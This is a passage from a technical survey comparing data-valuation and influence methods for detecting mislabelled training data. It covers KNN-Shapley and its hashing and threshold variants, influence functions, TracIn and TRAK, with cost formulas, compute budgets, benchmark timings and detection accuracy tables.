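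They also added randomly labelled points in a far corner of their two-dimensional dataset. The new points had Banzhaf values of zero and did not change the original points' Banzhaf values, but the original points' total Shapley value fell by more than 25%. This robustness is useful for payments because sellers can't profit from adding junk. It has a drawback for cleaning, because an error far from every validation point gets a Banzhaf value near zero and will not stand out. A point near a validation example also gets a value near zero if many correct neighbours already support that example.

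### Hash buckets

Sorting all the training points for every validation point becomes slow on large datasets, and most of that time is spent on points whose scores are close to zero. If K is at most 100, the 100th-nearest point must score between −0.01 and 0.01. Jia and colleagues therefore needed only about the 100 nearest neighbours to get every score within 0.01 of its exact value. They found these neighbours with locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns inputs to buckets so that similar inputs are likely to share one. The program then measures and sorts distances only for points that share a bucket with the validation point.

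LSH-Shapley, from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-VALUE*, removes the distances altogether. It assigns buckets by checking which side of several random planes each embedding falls on, and every training point in the validation point's bucket gets an equal vote. If the bucket holds M training points, M⁺ of them with the matching label, and H_M is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/M, then for M of at least 2 the scores are

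$$v_{\text{match}} = \frac{H_M}{M} - \frac{(M^+ - 1)(H_M - 1)}{M(M-1)}, \qquad v_{\text{other}} = -\frac{M^+ (H_M - 1)}{M(M-1)}$$

For example, if three of the four points in a bucket match, each of the three scores 0.34 and the fourth scores −0.27. The method works like the threshold version but uses a randomly shaped region instead of a fixed distance. With a single set of buckets, all points in a bucket with the same label get the same score, and a close neighbour can fall on the wrong side of a plane. Averaging over many random sets of buckets reduces both problems.

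Wang, Ma and colleagues designed the method for data markets, where the operator has to prove that it calculated payments correctly without revealing anyone's data. Such proofs require much less computation for counts than for distances and sorting. On 12 datasets, the method's AUROC stayed within 0.033 of exact KNN-Shapley's.

### Retraining the real model on nearby points

*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that only nearby points matter, but it uses the actual model instead of a nearest-neighbour one. For each validation point, it chooses a support set, the training points that can affect the prediction. In a decision tree, these are the training points that reach the branching point just above the validation point's leaf. The method then retrains the model on subsets of the support set to compute Shapley values, and gives all other training points a value of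 zero.

A support set of 10 points has 1,024 subsets, and validation points with overlapping support sets can share many of the trained models. For larger support sets, the researchers sample subsets instead. The values are exact when points outside the support set have no effect, as in threshold KNN. In other models, the error in a point's value is at most half the total amount by which outside points could change that point's contribution, because each outside point comes before it in only half of all orders.

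This bound is useful only if the outside effects are small, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these effects may not be small in highly nonconvex models, which include most neural networks. For deep networks, they define the support set as the K nearest points in the embedding, so the result depends on the embedding, just as it does in KNN-Shapley. The models are also retrained only on points from the support set. A network trained on ten similar images may behave very differently from one trained on the full dataset, so using the real architecture doesn't guarantee a better estimate of a point's value to the final model.

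## How time and memory grow with the dataset

The time needed to compute exact leave-one-out values grows with the square of the dataset's size, because doubling the number of training points doubles the number of models to train and makes each one take about twice as long. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that finding one point's exact effect on a neural network can be NP-complete in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. Influence functions, TracIn and KNN-Shapley all avoid retraining a model for each point, but their time and memory use depend on different quantities.

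### Costs in common symbols

In the table, n is the number of training points, m the number of validation points, p the number of model parameters, k the number of checkpoints and d the embedding length. E is the number of passes through the data during training, R is the number of random orders in Monte Carlo Shapley, and J and b are LiSSA's number of steps and batch size. Entries ignore constant factors. The total time is the one-off time plus n times the time per training point.

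| Method | One-off cost | Cost per training point | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | Enp + mp | Enp + mp | p |
| Monte Carlo Shapley | none | R(Enp + mp) | p |
| Influence functions, explicit inverse | np² + p³ + mp | p | p² |
| Influence functions, LiSSA | Jbp + mp | p | p |
| TracInCP | kmp | kp | kp |
| KNN-Shapley | embedding m points | embedding one point + m(d + log n) | (n + m)d |

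Wu and colleagues give the same leading terms for the explicit inverse and for KNN-Shapley. The entries for influence functions and TracInCP are for validation influence, and apply when the program averages the validation gradients before comparing them with any training point. Every method must also store its n scores.

These formulas count computing one gradient as p operations, which is far too low for image models. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so ResNet-50, with 25 million parameters, needs about 4 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) to process one image. Scoring can also be slower than training for the same number of images, because these methods need a separate gradient, or at least a separate dot product, for each example, while training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch.

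### The extra cost of self-influence

Validation influence requires only one inverse-Hessian-vector product in total. Self-influence requires one for each training point, which adds Jbp to the computation per point.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Klochkov and Liu recommend at least 200 LiSSA steps, and their formula for the batch size gives about 90 images. One inverse-Hessian-vector product then uses about 18,000 images, or 1.4% of the 1.28 million in ImageNet. For validation influence, this is much less work than computing the training gradients. Self-influence needs a separate product for each image, so computing it for all of ImageNet would take as much work as 18,000 passes through the dataset, while training usually takes about 90.

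These figures assume a damping value of 5. With damping of 0.01, the same formulas give about 94,000 steps, and a single product would use as many images as six or seven passes through ImageNet.

Factorising the Hessian greatly reduces the computation needed for self-influence. EK-FAC does most of its computation once, when it finds the main directions of curvature in each layer. For each example, it can then express a fully connected layer's inputs and output gradients in these directions, and add up the products of their squared entries, each divided by the damped curvature. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 3 million operations, roughly as many as computing the gradient itself. Total computation then grows in proportion to n, but the scores include EK-FAC's approximation errors.

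TracInCP needs no factorisation, because its self-influence score only requires the squared length of one gradient at each checkpoint.

### When KNN-Shapley becomes quadratic

KNN-Shapley compares every training point with every validation point. Its running time is close to linear in the number of training points if the validation set stays the same size, but many studies set aside a fixed share of the data for validation. If that share is always 10%, ten times as much data means a hundred times as many comparisons.

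Wang, Ma and colleagues timed KNN-Shapley on a 64-core server with 256 GB of memory. It took 28 seconds on a dataset of 10,000 points and 722 seconds on CIFAR-10 with 50,000, about 25 times as long for five times the data. The number of features had little effect. Two datasets of 10,000 points, one with 10 features and the other with 170, each took between 28 and 29 seconds, so sorting and other overheads probably took longer than calculating distances. The paper's text gives KNN-Shapley's longest time as 427 seconds, which contradicts its table, so the exact figures are uncertain.

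At the rate in the table, scoring all of ImageNet against 128,000 validation images would take about six days on the same server. Keeping the validation set at 5,000 images would cut this to under six hours, but a training image far from all 5,000 would get a score near zero, whatever its label.

Two of the variants described earlier reduce this time. Threshold KNN-Shapley replaces sorting, which takes time proportional to n log n, with a step that takes time proportional to n. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that it was about 30% faster than the original KNN-Shapley on large datasets with a 64-core AMD processor. The saving is modest because the program still has to calculate every distance. Threshold KNN-Shapley detected wrong labels about as well as the original on almost all of 13 datasets.

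LSH-Shapley saves far more time because it only counts the points in each hash bucket. On CIFAR-10, it took 4.2 seconds instead of 722. Its AUROC for detecting wrong labels stays within 0.033 of KNN-Shapley's. When Wang, Ma and colleagues added noise to the features instead, switching to LSH-Shapley changed the AUROC by between −0.076 and +0.156. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.950 to 0.899.

Both CIFAR-10 times appear to leave out the cost of computing the embeddings, which can be the largest cost of all. With 50,000 training points, 5,000 validation points and embeddings of length 2,048, the distances take

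$$50{,}000 \times 5{,}000 \times 2{,}048 \approx 5.1 \times 10^{11}$$

multiply-adds. Running ResNet-50 on the same 55,000 images takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁴, more than 400 times as many. By this count, the distances would only overtake the embeddings with about 2 million validation points. This and the budget below are rough calculations from the formulas, and real programs can spend most of their time on work that the formulas ignore, as the 722 seconds suggest. Teams that already have embeddings, for example from a search system, avoid this cost entirely.

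### A worked budget

The next table estimates how much computation each method needs for ResNet-50, measured in gradient computations. One gradient computation is a forward and backward pass of a single image through the network, which takes about three times as long as the forward pass alone. The estimates assume 90 training epochs, a validation set one tenth the size of the training set, three checkpoints and 300 random orders. They also assume that LiSSA uses 200 steps of 90 images with damping of 5, and that KNN-Shapley has to compute its embeddings, which have length 2,048.

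| Task | n = 1,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model once | 90,000 | 4.5 million | 115 million |
| Exact leave-one-out | 90 million | 225 billion | 150 trillion |
| Monte Carlo Shapley | 13.5 billion | 34 trillion | 22,000 trillion |
| Influence functions, validation influence | 31,000 | 85,000 | 1.4 million |
| Influence functions, self-influence | 30 million | 1.5 billion | 38 billion |
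| TracInCP, validation influence | 3,300 | 165,000 | 4.2 million |
| KNN-Shapley | 370 | 18,000 | 500,000 |

At ImageNet's size, all three families can measure harm on a validation set with less than 4% of the compute needed to train the model. A team that is training a large network anyway therefore has little reason to choose between them on speed alone. The exception is self-influence with LiSSA, which would take more compute than 300 training runs.

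With 1,000 points, LiSSA accounts for almost all of the computation for influence functions, because its number of steps doesn't fall as the dataset shrinks. Self-influence then takes a third as much computation as exact leave-one-out. Few people would train ResNet-50 on so little data, though. If a simple model trains in one second, exact leave-one-out values for 1,000 points take about 17 minutes on one processor, so an approximation hardly seems worthwhile.

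Memory depends on whether the team wants to reuse the gradients. In their ImageNet experiment, Garima and colleagues used three checkpoints and compressed each gradient to 1,472 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, storing these for every training image takes

$$1{,}280{,}000 \times 3 \times 1{,}472 \times 4 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{10} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 23 GB. The same storage would take 0.9 GB for 50,000 points and 18 MB for 1,000. KNN-Shapley's embeddings take about half as much space, 11.5 GB for ImageNet with its validation set.

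TracIn's gradients don't need to be stored if the validation set is already chosen. The program computes the average validation gradient at each checkpoint, goes through the training set once per checkpoint, and keeps only a running score for each image. The scores for all of ImageNet take up about 5 MB. Storing the 23 GB of gradients is only necessary for scoring the images against different validation data later without recomputing the training gradients.

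### Measured running times

The most direct comparison of running times for influence functions and TracIn comes from the benchmark of a code library, *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark ran both methods on one Nvidia A40 graphics card with 48 GB of memory, using 5,000 training images and 500 test images. The models were a small three-layer network with 110,000 parameters and ResNet-9, with 4.83 million. Conjugate gradients, LiSSA and Arnoldi are ways to compute the inverse-Hessian-vector products that influence functions need. Arnoldi keeps only the directions of highest curvature.

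| Method | Small network: time | Small network: memory | ResNet-9: time | ResNet-9: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, explicit inverse | failed | out of memory | failed | out of memory |
| Influence, conjugate gradients | 611 s | 967 MB | failed | out of memory |
| Influence, LiSSA | 499 s | 324 MB | failed | out of memory |
| Influence, Arnoldi | 456 s | 251 MB | 733 s | 16.4 GB |
| TracInCP, 10 checkpoints | 86 s | 214 MB | 2,250 s | 9.5 GB |
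| Gradient dot product, 1 checkpoint | 9 s | 214 MB | 227 s | 9.5 GB |
| TRAK, 1 model | 1.8 s | 207 MB | 37 s | 7.0 GB |
| Representer points | 1.1 s | 72 MB | 1.2 s | 0.3 GB |

The explicit Hessian inverse failed even on the small network because a Hessian for 110,000 parameters takes up about 48 GB, all of the card's memory. TracInCP's time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of checkpoints, but its memory use did not grow, presumably because the program loads one checkpoint at a time.

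TracInCP was at least five times faster than influence functions on the small network, but the test overstates how long influence functions would take for data cleaning. It scored every training image separately for each of the 500 test images, which required 500 inverse-Hessian-vector products. Conjugate gradients took 611 seconds to compute them all, or about 1.2 seconds per product. Someone cleaning data could average the validation gradients first, which would require only one product and one pass through the training gradients. They could expect to finish in roughly 9 seconds, the time a single-checkpoint dot product took. Computing self-influence for the 5,000 training images would take about 1.7 hours at the same rate per product.

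Storing a separate gradient for each of the 500 test images also explains much of the memory use. At 4 bytes per number, 500 gradients take 220 MB for the small network and 9.7 GB for ResNet-9, close to TracInCP's measured peaks. A single averaged gradient for ResNet-9 takes 19 MB. The two out-of-memory failures with iterative solvers therefore don't show that influence functions are impractical for a network this size, and Klochkov and Liu have run LiSSA on much larger networks.

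On ResNet-9, Arnoldi was three times faster than TracInCP with ten checkpoints. However, Deng, Li and colleagues rate Arnoldi's predictions of the results of retraining neural networks as no better than random, although it still did better than chance at finding wrong labels.

Their benchmark left out Data Shapley because of the retraining it needs. *OpenDataVal* includes it, along with KNN-Shapley, in a test with 1,000 training points and 100 validation points. Across three tabular datasets, two text datasets and one image dataset, Jiang and colleagues found that KNN-Shapley was one of the two fastest methods and Data Shapley was among the slowest. Data Shapley used a simple logistic regression model, but by default the software samples at least 300 random orders of the training points, which could mean training 300,000 models if no order stopped early.

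*OpenDataVal* also lists a method called "InfluenceFunction", but it differs from the Koh and Liang method in this comparison. It trains 1,000 models on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data, then compares the average performance of models trained with and without a given point. It never computes a Hessian, so its running time can't be used to judge the speed of Koh and Liang's method.

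Wu and colleagues compared running times for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a machine with a 1.80 GHz processor and 32 GB of memory. With embeddings from MobileNet, a small pretrained image network, KNN-Shapley was several orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives on large training sets. They published the results as a chart without exact times. None of these three benchmarks timed all three methods on the same machine, and differences in running time between benchmarks would mostly come from hardware and code.

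Data Shapley can also run quickly if it samples only a few orders, but its scores are then close to random. On the ten smaller datasets that Wang, Ma and colleagues used, it finished in 9 to 398 seconds, and its AUROC for detecting wrong labels never exceeded 0.585.

### Projecting gradients

Random projection, the sketching method described earlier, reduces the memory needed to store gradients and speeds up later dot products. If each compressed gradient has r numbers, the typical error in a dot product is about 1/√r times the product of the gradients' lengths, or about 2.6% of that product when r is 1,472. When two gradients are so close to perpendicular that their true dot product is smaller than this error, the score may have the wrong sign. The sign is more reliable for strongly helpful or harmful points, because their gradients are further from perpendicular to the validation gradient.

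Garima and colleagues describe a faster projection for fully connected layers. It compresses the layer's inputs and output gradients separately and then combines them, which avoids building the full gradient. This adds much more noise than projecting the full gradient directly. If the compressed gradient has 1,472 numbers, each of the two vectors is reduced to only about 38, and the typical error in a gradient's squared length rises from about 4% to 33%.

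Storing each example's layer inputs and output gradients as two uncompressed vectors may be better than storing projected gradients. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, or about 2 million weights, so storing its full gradients for ImageNet at three checkpoints would take 31 TB. The two vectors contain only 3,048 numbers, so storing them takes 47 GB. This is about twice as much as the projected gradients take, but it loses no accuracy. The dot product of two examples' gradients is the dot product of their inputs multiplied by the dot product of their output gradients, and self-influence requires only the squared length of each vector. However, according to Garima and colleagues, separate vectors don't work well with fast search.

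TRAK, which also projects gradients, took 37 seconds on ResNet-9, compared with 227 seconds for an ordinary gradient dot product. With one model, TRAK predicted the effects of retraining logistic regression less accurately than influence functions did. Averaging over 10 or 50 models made it as accurate, but this requires training all of those models first.

### Using only the last layer

Restricting the calculation to the last layer saves time and memory. It then requires only a forward pass and the gradient of the final layer, which takes about a third as long as computing a full gradient. Garima and colleagues did this for TracInCP and influence functions on CIFAR-10 because computing the Hessian for the whole network would have taken too much computation.

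Even the last layer's Hessian can be too large to invert explicitly. A last layer with 2,048 features and 10 classes has 20,480 weights, and its Hessian takes 1.7 GB of memory. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the Hessian takes about 17 TB, so the calculation still requires an iterative solver or a factorisation.

Representer point selection, in the last row of the *dattri* table, shows how much time a method can save by using only the last layer. Its running time barely changed between the small network and ResNet-9, although ResNet-9 has more than 40 times as many parameters. Deng, Li and colleagues rate it, like Arnoldi, as no better than random at predicting the results of retraining neural networks, but better than random at finding wrong labels. This suggests that last-layer information is more useful for finding suspicious labels than for predicting the effect of deleting them. It is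 only indirect evidence about last-layer TracIn and influence functions, because representer points use a different formula.

### Sampling and approximate search

Sampling can reduce several of the computing requirements in the first table. Using one checkpoint instead of ten cuts TracInCP's computation to about a tenth, but a single checkpoint may miss errors that the network had already memorised or had not yet begun to learn. Using a tenth of the validation set cuts KNN-Shapley's comparisons to a tenth and roughly triples the random error in an average score. Scoring only a sample of the training points doesn't make their scores less accurate, but the program can't find errors in the points it skips.

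Threshold KNN-Shapley can also work with a sample of the training set, because it only needs counts of nearby points. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used a 1% sample and added noise for privacy. With the least noise they report, its AUROC for detecting wrong labels was 0.913, 0.826 and 0.948 on three datasets. The same sampling made the original KNN-Shapley about 30 times slower, because its recursion depends on the sorted data.

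Jia and colleagues used an approximate neighbour search that finds only the 100 or so training points nearest each validation point, without comparing that validation point with the whole training set. The search may miss some true neighbours, and every training point beyond the cut-off gets a score of zero. This is acceptable for finding the worst training points near the validation data, but the remaining points can't be ranked.

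Garima and colleagues suggest a similar search for TracIn. The program joins a training point's gradients from all the checkpoints into one long vector and loads the vectors into a search index. It can then quickly find the training points that most helped a prediction or, by reversing the sign of the query, those that most harmed it. The index is useful for investigating many individual mistakes. It saves little time when cleaning a whole dataset, because computing the training gradients takes most of the time and comparing each of them with one averaged validation gradient is already fast.

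## Which method finds more mislabelled points

For a large network, influence functions, TracIn and KNN-Shapley can all measure how much training points harm performance on a validation set, using a small fraction of the compute needed for training, so the choice between them depends mostly on accuracy. In six studies, researchers planted wrong labels and compared at least one of these methods with others, but the best method differed between studies.

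| Study | Data and model | Wrong labels | Ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 10%, flipped | Lowest data value | KNN-Shapley beat leave-one-out |
| Garima and colleagues | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-56 | 10%, the model's top wrong class | Self-influence | TracIn beat influence functions |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,000 points, logistic regression | 5–20%, random | Lowest data value | KNN-Shapley beat random, but Data-OOB beat both |
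| Deng, Li and colleagues | 5,000 images, several models | Flipped | Self-influence | TracIn and influence functions got the same grades |
| Wang, Song and colleagues | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 | 10%, random | Data value | KNN-Shapley beat influence functions |
| Li and colleagues | 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 | 5–40%, random | Validation influence | The winner depended on the surrogate |

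None of the six studies tests influence functions, TracIn and KNN-Shapley together. Wang, Song and colleagues come closest, because their data value embedding is related to TracIn, but they used only 1,000 images. Any overall ranking therefore has to combine experiments that differ in several ways.

### TracIn against influence functions on self-influence

In the best-known result in TracIn's favour, from 2020, Garima and colleagues added about 5,000 wrong labels to CIFAR-10, which lowered the test accuracy of a ResNet-56 from 93.4% to 87.0%. They then ranked the images by self-influence. The first 10,000 images in TracIn's ranking, 20% of the total, contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The first 10,000 ranked by influence functions or by representer points contained fewer than half, and a random 10,000 would contain about a fifth.

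Both methods used only the last layer of the network. If p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y is the label written as a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and h is the vector of features entering the last layer, the gradient of the loss for that layer's weights has squared length

$$\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2 = \lVert p - y \rVert^2 \, \lVert h \rVert^2$$

TracIn's self-influence adds up this quantity over the checkpoints. The first factor measures how badly the model predicts the label. If the model splits its probability between the label and one other class, this factor is 0.02 when the label gets 90% and 1.96 when it gets 1%. Last-layer TracIn therefore ranks points in nearly the same order as their average loss over training, apart from the effect of the features' length.

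TracIn used nine checkpoints spread over 270 epochs, while influence functions used only the final model. By then the network had memorised most of the wrong labels, so p − y was close to zero for most mislabelled points as well as for correctly labelled ones. The two methods therefore differed in the number of checkpoints as well as the formula, and averaging influence functions over the same nine checkpoints would have been a fairer test. Weighting the checkpoints equally instead of by learning rate made little difference to TracIn's results.

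Memorisation probably isn't the whole explanation, because TracIn also beat influence functions on MNIST. There the network reached 89.94% accuracy on training data with 10% wrong labels, about what it would score if it had learned all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. Both methods used every layer this time. However, Garima and colleagues estimated the influence functions with random sketches and reported significant noise in the scores. TracIn scores computed at every training step found errors slightly faster than TracInCP did.

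Deng, Li and colleagues also ranked points by self-influence, but found no clear difference between the two families. They graded each method as similar to random, better than random or much better. TracInCP and all four ways of computing influence functions did much better than random with logistic regression. With neural networks, only TRAK did much better than random, while TracInCP and three of the four influence-function methods did better. The fourth, the explicit Hessian inverse, got the lowest grade; it had run out of memory in their timing test. These grades are too coarse to rule out a moderate lead for either family.

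Grad-Cos, a variant of the gradient dot product, did no better than random. It divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients. Gradient-based self-influence compares a point's gradient with itself, so it measures only the gradient's length, and dividing that out gives every training point a score of 1.

### KNN-Shapley on small datasets

Wu and colleagues compared KNN-Shapley with exact leave-one-out, leave-one-out for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and two sampling methods for the Shapley value. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a naive Bayes classifier on spam messages and a logistic regression on flower images. They flipped 20% of the spam labels and 10% of the labels in the other two datasets. KNN-Shapley found errors fastest on all three datasets, and all the Shapley methods beat both forms of leave-one-out.

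Leave-one-out with a nearest-neighbour classifier gives almost every point a score of zero, and it did about as badly as random on Fashion-MNIST with all five embeddings. But the study didn't include influence functions or TracIn. Beating exact leave-one-out is not evidence of beating them, because exact leave-one-out is affected by random variation between training runs, which methods that score a single trained model avoid.

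Jiang and colleagues tested KNN-Shapley in *OpenDataVal* on nine datasets, using logistic regression on 1,000 training points and repeating each experiment 50 times. KNN-Shapley, Data Shapley and two other methods formed a middle group that clearly beat random guessing. Data-OOB, which scores each point using models that were not trained on it, did better still. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset, with 20% of labels wrong, Data-OOB had an F1 of 0.65, KNN-Shapley 0.53 and random guessing 0.29. They found broadly the same pattern with decision trees and support vector machines, which they tried on some of the datasets.

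*OpenDataVal* also rates its "InfluenceFunction" as no better than random at finding wrong labels. This is Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang's estimator, the retraining method from the timing comparison, not the Hessian-based one. Its scores are probably too noisy for this task. About 700 of the 1,000 models are trained on any given point and 300 are not. If accuracy varies between subsets with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If removing all 200 wrong labels would raise accuracy by five points, each one accounts for an average of 0.025 points, about a third of that standard error.

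To calculate F1, Jiang and colleagues split the scores into two clusters and flag the lower one, which may also reduce F1 more for some methods than for others. If the scores form a single bell-shaped group, the split falls near the middle and flags about half the data. Even if that half contained all 200 wrong labels, F1 would be only 0.57. Data-OOB's scores often gather near 0 and 1, which makes them easy to split.

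Wang, Song and colleagues tested the Hessian-based method and Feldman and Zhang's estimator, which they call the empirical influence function. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, already trained on ImageNet, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs. The table gives the average AUROC over three randomly corrupted datasets.

| Method | AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley | 0.760 | 0.018 |
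| Data value embedding | 0.667 | 0.031 |
| Influence functions | 0.654 | 0.054 |
| Data Shapley | 0.582 | 0.029 |
| Empirical influence function | 0.552 | 0.017 |
| Datamodels | 0.520 | 0.008 |
| TRAK | 0.511 | 0.012 |

Hessian-based influence functions scored about 0.10 higher than the empirical version, so *OpenDataVal*'s result is weak evidence about how well they work. Data Shapley, the empirical influence function and datamodels each relied on 1,000 trained models. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute these three methods' low scores to too few samples and the randomness of training.

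The gap between data value embedding and influence functions is smaller than the standard deviation of either, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. The experiment also put data value embedding at a disadvantage, because its formula assumes SGD and the network was trained with Adam. KNN-Shapley's lead is larger and more convincing. It used K = 5 and features from the ResNet-18, which was pretrained to recognise objects in more than a million ImageNet photographs. Those features probably place most CIFAR-10 images near others of the same class, which makes a wrong label easy to spot.

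In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang and colleagues used 100 neighbours for the same number of training points. With K = 100, the only mislabelled point among the 100 nearest to a validation point scores −0.009 for that validation point, whether it is the closest or the hundredth. With K = 5, it would score about −0.2 if it were among the five nearest and about −0.01 if it were the hundredth. *OpenDataVal* may therefore understate how well KNN-Shapley can do. Weighting neighbours by distance, which Wang, Mittal and Jia found helpful, also favours the closest ones, and a faster approximation of it did as well as their exact version on many datasets.

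### Damaged inputs and the most helpful points

A good detector of wrong labels may do poorly on other kinds of bad data. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the inputs instead of changing labels, LAVA was generally the best method, though it had been close to random at finding wrong labels. LAVA measures how much work it would take to turn the training data into the validation data, and scores each point by how much that amount would change if the point had more weight. Its default settings make it sensitive to changes in the inputs, and its results varied a lot between datasets. Data-OOB and the Shapley methods, including KNN-Shapley, still beat random, but exact leave-one-out and the empirical influence function did not.

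KNN-Shapley also did well at finding watermarked images, which carry a visible planted pattern and an assigned label that doesn't fit the image. In three datasets where Wu and colleagues watermarked 10% of the training images, KNN-Shapley matched or beat every alternative that finished in time. Finding these images is probably easier than finding plain labelling errors, which have no such pattern.

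*OpenDataVal* has two more tests, both on data with 20% wrong labels. In the point addition test, a model trains on the lowest-valued points first, so accuracy should stay low for longer if the valuation method is good. Data-OOB did best, followed by a group that included Data Shapley. In the point removal test, the highest-valued points are removed first, so accuracy should fall quickly if the method is good. KNN-Shapley and Data Shapley were among the best here. On one dataset, removing the top 20% of points as ranked by the leading methods cut accuracy to 75% or less. Data-OOB was often worse than random in this test, while the empirical influence function beat random, although it had failed to find wrong labels.

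The point addition test is more relevant to data cleaning, because cleaning requires the bottom of the ranking to be right. A method can identify errors without showing which correctly labelled points matter most. For example, Data-OOB gives its top score to any point that is always predicted correctly by the models trained without it, even if the training set contains hundreds of similar points and removing that one would change nothing.

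### How the surrogate can decide the winner

Li and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison of TracIn and influence functions, and either method could win depending on the behaviour surrogate. They explain such disagreements by describing each influence score with three choices: the behaviour it measures, the change it makes to the training data, and the training process that responds to the change. If B is the behaviour, q is a validation example, θ̂ is the trained model and θᵢ is the model after the change to point i, the influence is the average of

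$$B(q, \theta_i) - B(q, \hat\theta)$$

over any randomness in training. If two methods make different choices, they can rank points differently even if both calculate their own quantity exactly. If they make the same choices and still disagree, at least one has an approximation error.

One experiment used logistic regression on 20,000 clothing images, where the effects could be computed accurately. Rankings of images by their effect on the loss and by their effect on the correct class's logit had a Kendall's tau of 0.41. The training process mattered even more. Rankings based on a single gradient step, which TracIn builds on, had a tau of only 0.04 with rankings based on moving to a new minimum, as influence functions do. The two families of methods can therefore produce almost unrelated rankings even before either makes an approximation. They may still agree about wrong labels, because these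 rankings covered ordinary images, most of which have small effects.

For methods that use gradients, the influence of giving point i slightly more weight is approximately

$$-\, s_B^\top \, J_q \, R \, J_i^\top \, s_i$$

sᵢ is the gradient of the training point's loss with respect to the model's outputs, and s_B is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the outputs for q. The matrices J contain the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. R describes how training responds, and is the learning rate times the identity matrix for one gradient step and the inverse Hessian for influence functions.

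Changing the surrogate changes s_B, which determines how much each validation example counts. For the loss, s_B is p − y, which is almost zero for an example that the model classifies correctly with confidence. The correct class's entry in s_B has a magnitude of 0.9 if the model gives that class a probability of 10%, but only 0.01 if the probability is 99%. A few badly predicted examples can therefore dominate the average. If B is the correct class's logit, this entry is 1 for every example. The third surrogate, the hard margin, is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and it also weights every example equally.

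Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 40 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with random label errors, then measured influence on 5,000 clean validation images. They computed the scores from only the final block of layers and the classification layer. TracIn summed gradient dot products over checkpoints saved every 10 epochs, GradSim used a gradient dot product from the final model only, and LiSSA approximated influence functions. The table gives the results with 20% of labels wrong, averaged over three training runs.

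| Method and surrogate | AUPRC | AUROC | Precision at 1% | Precision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim, loss | 0.401 | 0.653 | 0.843 | 0.511 |
| GradSim, logit | 0.345 | 0.598 | 0.995 | 0.389 |
| GradSim, hard margin | 0.402 | 0.638 | 0.899 | 0.514 |
| TracIn, loss | 0.349 | 0.501 | 0.810 | 0.537 |
| TracIn, logit | 0.602 | 0.716 | 0.970 | 0.831 |
| TracIn, hard margin | 0.468 | 0.604 | 0.902 | 0.704 |
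| LiSSA, loss | 0.535 | 0.759 | 0.964 | 0.651 |
| LiSSA, logit | 0.421 | 0.642 | 0.995 | 0.492 |
| LiSSA, hard margin | 0.587 | 0.742 | 0.992 | 0.781 |
| Random | 0.198 | 0.497 | 0.194 | 0.197 |

A study that tried only one surrogate could have reported a clear win for either influence functions or TracIn. With the loss as the surrogate, as in most earlier studies, influence functions scored 0.535 on AUPRC and TracIn scored 0.349. With the logit, TracIn scored 0.602 and influence functions 0.421. When each method used its best surrogate, TracIn scored 0.602 and influence functions 0.587, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

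The best choice also depends on how many images people can check. In the top 1% (450 images), LiSSA with the logit found about 448 errors, more than TracIn with any surrogate. In the top 10%, TracIn with the logit found about 3,740 of the 9,000 errors, compared with about 2,210 for LiSSA with the logit.

In this framework, the same change of surrogate can affect the two methods differently because each applies a different R to s_B. The framework doesn't predict which surrogate will work well with which method. Li and colleagues recommend testing several for each task. They also found that results depend on the surrogate in a similar way in language models.

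TracIn with the logit had the highest average AUPRC at every error rate, rising from 0.329 with 5% of labels wrong to 0.800 with 40%. Random ranking also scores higher when more labels are wrong, which accounts for much of that rise. The next table gives the AUPRC on four networks with 20% of labels wrong.

| Network | GradSim, loss | LiSSA, loss | TracIn, loss | TracIn, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
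| ResNet-18 | 0.401 | 0.535 | 0.349 | 0.602 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.306 | 0.409 | 0.501 | 0.746 |
| VGG-19 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.441 | 0.801 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.350 | 0.647 |

With the loss as the surrogate, LiSSA beat TracIn only on ResNet-18. On the other three networks, TracIn won with either surrogate, and no other surrogate would have closed the gap for LiSSA. Training time may explain this as much as architecture does, since the other networks trained for 100 epochs instead of 40 and had longer to memorise the wrong labels. TracIn is less affected by memorisation because it weights each checkpoint by the learning rate, which fell to almost zero by the end of training. The final model therefore had little effect on TracIn's scores, whereas LiSSA and GradSim depend on it entirely.

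LiSSA and GradSim also had nearly identical scores on VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, as they did with the other two surrogates, so the inverse Hessian apparently had almost no effect there. Once a network predicts its training labels with near certainty, the curvature of the loss falls towards zero, and damping of 0.05 can outweigh it in nearly every direction, reducing the method to a plain dot product. LiSSA also ran for only 50 steps, while Klochkov and Liu's rule would require over 10,000 for all of ResNet-18 at this damping. The last block alone might need fewer, but a better solver could well improve the results for influence functions.

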